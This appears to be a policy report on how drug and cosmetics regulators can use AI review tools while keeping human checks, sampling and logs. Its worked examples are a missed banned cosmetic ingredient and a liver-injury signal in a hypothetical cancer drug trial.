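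Suppose the tools reduce working hours in the same proportion as they reduced the ten-month review in the earlier example. Without added checking, each application takes 80% of the original hours, so an agency that has lost a fifth of its reviewers can handle as many applications as before. With checking, each application takes 85%, and the agency can handle only about 94% as many (80 / 85). The easiest way for a short-staffed agency to close that gap is to skip the check.

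When experienced reviewers retire and newcomers with AI tools replace them, the agency relies more on inexperienced reviewers. In the radiology experiments, inexperienced participants were the most likely to follow wrong advice. Experienced reviewers may also remember reasons for earlier decisions that a search of the files doesn't reveal.

Without AI tools, some review work may have no one to do it. FDA can't hire 1,000 specialists in a month, and until it does hire them, patients will wait longer for new drugs. Using AI for simple checks is a sensible way to free the remaining reviewers for work only they can do, such as judging the safety data.

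### Where the saved hours go

Suppose reviewers spend 2,000 hours on an application and tools save 15% of that after checking, or 300 hours. The regulator can use them in three ways:

- **Shorter deadlines.** If the hours come from work that holds up the rest, the ten-month review could end a month and a half sooner. Patients who are waiting for a good drug gain, and so does the company.
- **Deeper review.** At two minutes a page, reviewers could read another 9,000 pages. European assessors could use the time to rerun a company's main analyses from patient data, as FDA statisticians do. The people who gain are patients whom an undetected problem would have harmed.
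- **Fewer staff.** The regulator could handle the same number of applications with 85 reviewers in place of 100, which saves money for taxpayers or for the companies that pay the fees.

A regulator can use each hour an AI tool saves for faster decisions, more thorough reviews or a smaller payroll, but not for more than one of these. If it promises all three, it has to say how many hours go to each.

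Most incentives favour speed and savings. According to Cohen and colleagues, regulators are typically judged on how many applications they handle on time. The FDA's targets are 300 days for standard reviews and 180 for priority reviews, and the EMA's are 210 and 150. Nobody sets a comparable target for how much of the evidence reviewers read. Unless managers reserve some of the saved time for reading, it will probably be spent on meeting the next deadline.

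The best use of the time saved by faster review depends on the product. When a drug treats a fatal disease that has no other treatment, each month of delay harms patients, so a regulator can justify putting much of the time saved toward an earlier decision. For the twentieth drug of its kind, patients lose little by waiting, so the time is better spent looking for problems. Companies can sell ordinary cosmetics after filing, so quicker checks mainly let officials find faulty products sooner or examine more products.

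Shorter deadlines are also hard to reverse. Once companies plan their launches around an eight-month review, a regulator will struggle to return to ten months if the tool misses too much. It would be safer to keep the old deadline for the first year, use the saved hours to re-read a sample of what the tool covered, and shorten the deadline only if reviewers find few new problems.

Cohen and colleagues propose two remedies for the December surge that would also suit AI-assisted review. A regulator could spread its approvals more evenly over the year, or it could hold some of the drugs it approved in a busy period for a second review before they go on sale. Applications that staff finished unusually fast with AI could also get a second review. This would delay a few good drugs by some weeks, but give the regulator a chance to catch a mistake before any patient took the drug.

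## Two applications worked through: a cosmetics filing and a new drug

A regulator that wants to save staff time without missing dangerous products has to decide how much people will check for each kind of output. Three questions settle most cases:

- How much harm would an error do if nobody noticed it?
- How easily can a person check the output against its source?
- Could the regulator reverse the decision before most of the harm occurred?

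The questions about harm and reversal belong together, because what counts is the harm done before someone corrects the error. If a face cream gives 50 people a month a mild rash and leaves the shops after two months, 100 people get a rash. If a drug causes one liver failure a month and stays on sale for three years, 36 people suffer one. The answers lead to four arrangements:

| | Output easy to check | Output hard to check |
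|---|---|---|
| **Little harm before reversal** | The tool does the work, and people check what it flags | The same, but people also read a sample of what it didn't flag |
| **Serious harm before reversal** | The tool does the work, and a person checks every output against its source | A person does the work first, then compares the result with the tool's |

The regulator should answer the questions when it approves a tool, because a reviewer facing a deadline will be tempted to call every output easy to check.

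### How published schemes set the level of control

Governments already sort AI systems by risk, and Canada's scheme comes closest to this rule. Its four levels range from decisions with brief, reversible effects to decisions with permanent, irreversible ones. The European Commission has to consider how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome before it adds a use to the AI Act's high-risk list. The White House budget office asks whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI that companies use to produce evidence about drugs. It bases risk on both how much a model influences a decision and the consequences of a wrong decision.

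Shanghai's drug regulator is introducing grades from A to D for cosmetics companies, based on their products, quality systems and credit records, according to its annual report for 2025.

| Scheme | What sets the level | What the level applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | How serious, lasting and reversible the effects are, among other risks | A system |
| US budget office | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | A use |
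| EU AI Act | Mainly whether the use is on a list or part of a regulated product | A system and its purpose |
| FDA's draft guidance | The model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision | A model in a particular use |
| Shanghai | Product, quality system and credit record | A company |

None of these schemes has a separate criterion for how easily a person can check an output against its source. Two tools in the same drug review could therefore receive the same level even if one tool's output takes a minute to verify and the other's takes days. The schemes also include little about how much a person has to read. At Canada's two higher levels, a person must make the final decision but could do so after reading only a summary.

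### A face cream and the documents behind it

An ordinary face cream usually belongs in the top row of the first table. Under 国务院's *化妆品监督管理条例* (2020), China's main regulation on cosmetics, the company completes the filing by submitting its documents through NMPA's online platform. The regulator publishes the details within five working days. Under 国家市场监督管理总局's *化妆品注册备案管理办法* (2021), officials who find a defect before then can withhold publication until the company corrects it.

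In practice, officials check a filing twice. Wang, Pu and colleagues (2025), who work for public bodies in Nanjing, describe both checks in *从标准化角度浅谈如何做好国产普通化妆品备案工作*. Officials have five working days for the first check, which is mainly formal, and another 90 for the second, which is a deeper technical check. Two reviewers may ask for completely different corrections to the same label. If officials find a fault in the label during the second check, the company may even have to scrap packaging it printed after the first. A tool that compares documents in minutes could find many of these faults in the first five days.

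NMPA's *化妆品注册备案资料管理规定* (2021) sets out what the documents must contain, and much of it suits software:

| Check | Requirement | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Product information form, name, formula, product standard, draft label, test report and safety assessment | Fixed list |
| Ingredient names | Each name is in the official catalogue or belongs to a registered or filed new ingredient | Exact comparison |
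| Formula | Percentages by weight, in descending order | Arithmetic |
| Banned ingredients | None in the formula | Comparison with the current list, including other names |
| Label and product standard | Same directions, warnings, storage conditions and shelf life | Text comparison |
| Packaging pictures | Nothing beyond the draft label | Image recognition, with a person checking unclear pictures |
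| Test report | Same product details as the filing, and samples from one batch | Text comparison |
| Medical claims | None, whether stated or implied | A language model proposes, an official decides |

The cosmetics regulation bans medical claims. An official has to judge whether a phrase such as "calms irritated skin" implies a treatment, and whether the safety assessment supports its conclusion. The tool can confirm only that the assessment is in the filing and covers every ingredient.

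Since 29 July 2026, software has had less to check. Companies now keep the safety files on individual ingredients in their own archives, according to CIRS Group's *Interpretation on Matters Concerning Cosmetic Registration and Filing by China NMPA*. 第一财经 reports that products with similar formulas, such as shades of one lipstick, can share safety and efficacy data after a scientific assessment. A tool can compare the formulas and list the differences, but an official who doubts an ingredient's safety file has to ask the company for it. In its earlier reform plan, NMPA (2025) encouraged provincial regulators to do more audits of whether filing data are authentic.

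### How many filings people should read

These figures are invented for illustration, except the scale, which is close to Shanghai's 20,775 first filings of domestic products in 2025. A city receives 20,000 filings a year, and 5,000 of them are deficient. An official needs 40 minutes to read a filing and overlooks 15% of the deficient ones. The tool flags 90% of the deficient filings and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Officials need 10 minutes to settle each of the 6,000 flagged filings. Of the 14,000 unflagged filings, 500 are deficient.

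Officials should read some unflagged filings in full because of who will use the product or who makes it. NMPA's rules on filing documents already deny three groups an exemption from toxicology tests that is open to other ordinary cosmetics: products for children, products with new ingredients still under safety monitoring, and products from companies under special supervision. If these groups make up 5% of the unflagged filings, officials read all 700 of them and a random tenth of the other 13,300.

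| Arrangement | Hours a year | Deficient filings missed |
|---|---|---|
| Officials read everything, without the tool | 13,300 | 750 |
| Officials check only the flags | 1,000 | 500 |
| Officials check the flags, the three groups and a tenth of the rest | 2,350 | 438 |
| Officials check the flags and read all unflagged filings | 10,300 | 75 |

Reading the random tenth finds only about 40 deficient filings, so its main purpose is to expose faults in the tool. If a fault lets the same deficiency through in one of every 100 unflagged filings, officials reading about 111 such filings a month have a 61% chance of finding an example within one month and an 85% chance within two.

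The tool's miss rate affects the result most. If the tool misses 25% of deficient filings instead of 10%, the recommended arrangement misses about 1,100, which is worse than having officials read everything without it. Doubling the random sample from a tenth to a fifth would help far less. With the tool that misses 10%, it would take nearly 900 more hours and reduce the misses by about 40. A city should therefore use its first spare hours to test the tool.

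### A banned ingredient that the tool let through

In this example, NMPA adds an ingredient to its banned list in March, but the tool keeps using the old list. A company files a cream containing the ingredient in April, and the tool doesn't flag it. In June an official reads the cream's formula as part of the random sample and recognises the ingredient's name.

This kind of mistake is easy to make. 浙江省计量与标准化学会's *进口普通化妆品备案指引* (2026), a draft guide for importers, refers to the banned list by the number of a 2021 notice. A developer who copied the ingredients from that notice alone would miss anything NMPA added later.

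The log for a cosmetics filing can be much shorter than the one for a drug. It needs the versions of the filing and the tool, the date of each list the tool used, the result of every check, any pages or pictures the software couldn't read, and the official's decision on each flag. It should also record whether the filing was in the random sample.

Here the date of the banned list matters most. If the tool used the old list for 60 working days, it checked about 4,800 filings against that list. The regulator can find those filings in the log and have a program compare their formulas with the current list the same day. NMPA's *普通化妆品备案管理基本数据集* (2022), a data standard, treats the formula as a separate set of data, so nobody should have to extract it again.

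The regulator then has to get the cream off the market. Because the defect concerns safety, the regulator can order the company both to correct the filing and to suspend sales. If the cream may harm people's health, the company must stop production, recall what it has sold, and tell shops and consumers to stop selling or using it. The regulator can order a recall if the company doesn't start one. If the goods are worth at least 10,000 yuan, the fine for using a banned ingredient is 15 to 30 times their value. In serious cases, the regulator cancels the filing and refuses new ones from the company for ten years.

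These powers work only if officials use them quickly. Wang and colleagues found that some companies delay or ignore corrections, partly because the technical bodies that find the defects can't enforce corrections and the rules set no specific deadline. A faster tool doesn't solve that problem. When the defect is a banned ingredient, the regulator should suspend sales at once instead of waiting for a correction.

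A company may also leave the banned ingredient out of the formula it submits. Neither software nor an official can then find it in the documents, but a laboratory can find it by testing the product. Shanghai tested 1,590 cosmetics in 2025 under its own sampling programme, and 13 failed. Of the city's 330 cosmetics cases that year, 194 came from complaints and reports. A light document check is therefore acceptable partly because testing and complaints can reveal problems it misses.

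### A liver signal in a cancer drug

For a new cancer drug, an undetected error could kill patients before the regulator reverses its decision, so the bottom row of the first table applies. Tools can search the dossier, compare tables and check whether numbers agree, as long as a person checks each result against its source. A summary of the pivotal trial, the main trial on which the application relies, is much harder to check. The physician should read that trial and write an assessment before seeing the summary.

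In a hypothetical trial, 600 patients received the new drug and 600 the standard treatment. The physician reads the trial report, the main tables and the case histories, and finds one patient on the new drug who developed hepatitis and jaundice. The physician writes that the drug may damage the liver and that someone should look for more cases. The system stores this note and records the time before it releases the tool's summary.

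An ordinary program then searches the laboratory results of all 1,200 patients for anyone whose ALT, a liver enzyme, rose above three times the normal limit while their bilirubin, the substance that causes jaundice, rose above twice the limit. It finds the patient with hepatitis and three more, all on the new drug. The company's table of side effects leaves out these three because the trial doctors recorded the abnormal values without naming a disease. A search of the animal studies also finds one that reports liver damage in dogs, and a toxicologist reads it in full.

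The physician opens all four patients' records. One patient had a tumour that blocked the bile duct, which explains the results without the drug and leaves three cases. A statistical test wouldn't have flagged the drug, because if it had no effect on the liver, all three cases would still fall in the drug group by chance one time in eight (0.5³).

Regulators take such cases seriously anyway. By a rule of thumb known as Hy's law, roughly one in ten patients with this combination of results and no other explanation will die or need a liver transplant. The expected rate among all patients who take the drug is

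3/600 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

If 20,000 patients a year take the drug, about ten will die or need a transplant. This estimate is based on only three cases, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

The physician then opens the tool's summary, which mentions "one case of hepatitis" and correctly cites the company's table of side effects. A reviewer who started from the summary could have checked that table, found one case and moved on.

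The regulator asks the company about all three patients. The company blames another medicine for one case, but the physician checks the dates and finds that the patient's ALT rose before they took that medicine. The physician then signs this conclusion: "Three of 600 patients had liver injury that the drug probably caused. The benefit outweighs this risk only if patients have monthly liver tests and stop treatment when the results worsen." The record links this conclusion to the three patients' results, the first note, the tool's summary and the company's reply.

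### What it costs to read the trial first

These figures are also illustrative. As in the earlier example, tools save 300 of a review's 2,000 hours, after subtracting the time spent checking. Reading the pivotal trial and comparing it with the summary takes 120 hours, while checking only the pages that the summary cites takes 20. Reading the trial first therefore uses 100 of the 300 hours saved.

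Assume that the tool's summary leaves out 20% of serious safety signals, that a physician who reads the trial misses 10%, and that the physician follows up every signal in the summary.

| Arrangement | Hours on the pivotal trial | Signals missed per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the summary's cited pages | 20 | 20 |
| Reading first, if the physician and the tool err independently | 120 | 2 |
| Reading first, if the tool also misses every signal the physician misses | 120 | 10 |

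Here the overlap between the physician's errors and the tool's matters most. If their errors are independent, doubling either one's miss rate raises the combined figure only from 2 to 4. If the tool also misses every signal the physician misses, the figure is 10, and the summary adds nothing to what the physician finds alone. Even then, having the physician read first halves the number of missed signals. A regulator can measure the overlap by giving the same old dossiers to its reviewers and its tool.

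If one application in ten contains a serious signal, 1,000 applications contain 100. Reading the applications first would take 100,000 more hours and catch between 10 and 18 signals that the summary left out. Each of those signals would take about 5,600 to 10,000 hours to find, or roughly three to five years of one person's work. That is a lot of work, but a missed signal like the one in the example could lead to ten deaths or transplants a year, many of which regular tests could prevent. In the cosmetics example, finding each further deficient filing would take officials only about 22 hours, but most of these filings would contain label mistakes that the company can correct later.

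### Who answers for an error that gets through

Each example fails at a different point if the regulator removes the tool, the human check or the record. NMPA hasn't specified who is responsible for an AI application, so the last column is a proposal.

| Missing part | Where the error gets through | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cream: tool | An official reading a 40-line formula overlooks the banned ingredient under an unfamiliar name | The official, and the manager who set the workload |
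| Cream: check | The tool uses the old list, and nobody reads the filings it passes | The manager who dropped the sample |
| Cream: record | An official finds the ingredient in one cream but can't tell which other filings the tool checked against the old list | The unit that runs the tool |
| Drug: tool | The physician finds the hepatitis case but not the patients who appear only in the laboratory data | The head of the clinical team, who decides how to search the data |
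| Drug: check | "One case of hepatitis" passes from the summary into the signed report | The physician who signed it |
| Drug: record | The regulator learns that the summaries ignore laboratory data but can't tell which other reviews relied on them | The unit that runs the tool |

The company remains responsible for its product in every case. The cosmetics regulation makes it answer for the product's safety and the truth of its documents, and a person in the industry told Xinhua in October 2026 that lighter filing requirements haven't changed this. However, the company's responsibility doesn't excuse a regulator that left an outdated list in use for months.

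An official should answer only for work that the regulator assigned and gave them time to do. If a manager decides that people will read a tenth of the unflagged filings, the official who reads that tenth carefully isn't to blame for a bad cream in the other nine-tenths. A physician who had 120 hours for the pivotal trial and signed without reading it should answer for that. The log can help distinguish these cases because it records which filings were in the sample and what the physician wrote before seeing the summary.

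Chinese law already provides for penalties on the regulator's side. Under a 2020 regulation, a body that carries out technical reviews of cosmetics can receive a warning and public criticism if it neglects its duties and causes a major error. If the consequences are serious, its head and the staff directly responsible can lose their posts. Officials who neglect their duties face similar discipline. The regulation doesn't mention AI, so a disciplinary body would have to decide whether relying on an approved tool counts as neglect. That decision would be easier if the regulator had put in writing, before the tool went into use, what its staff had to read themselves.
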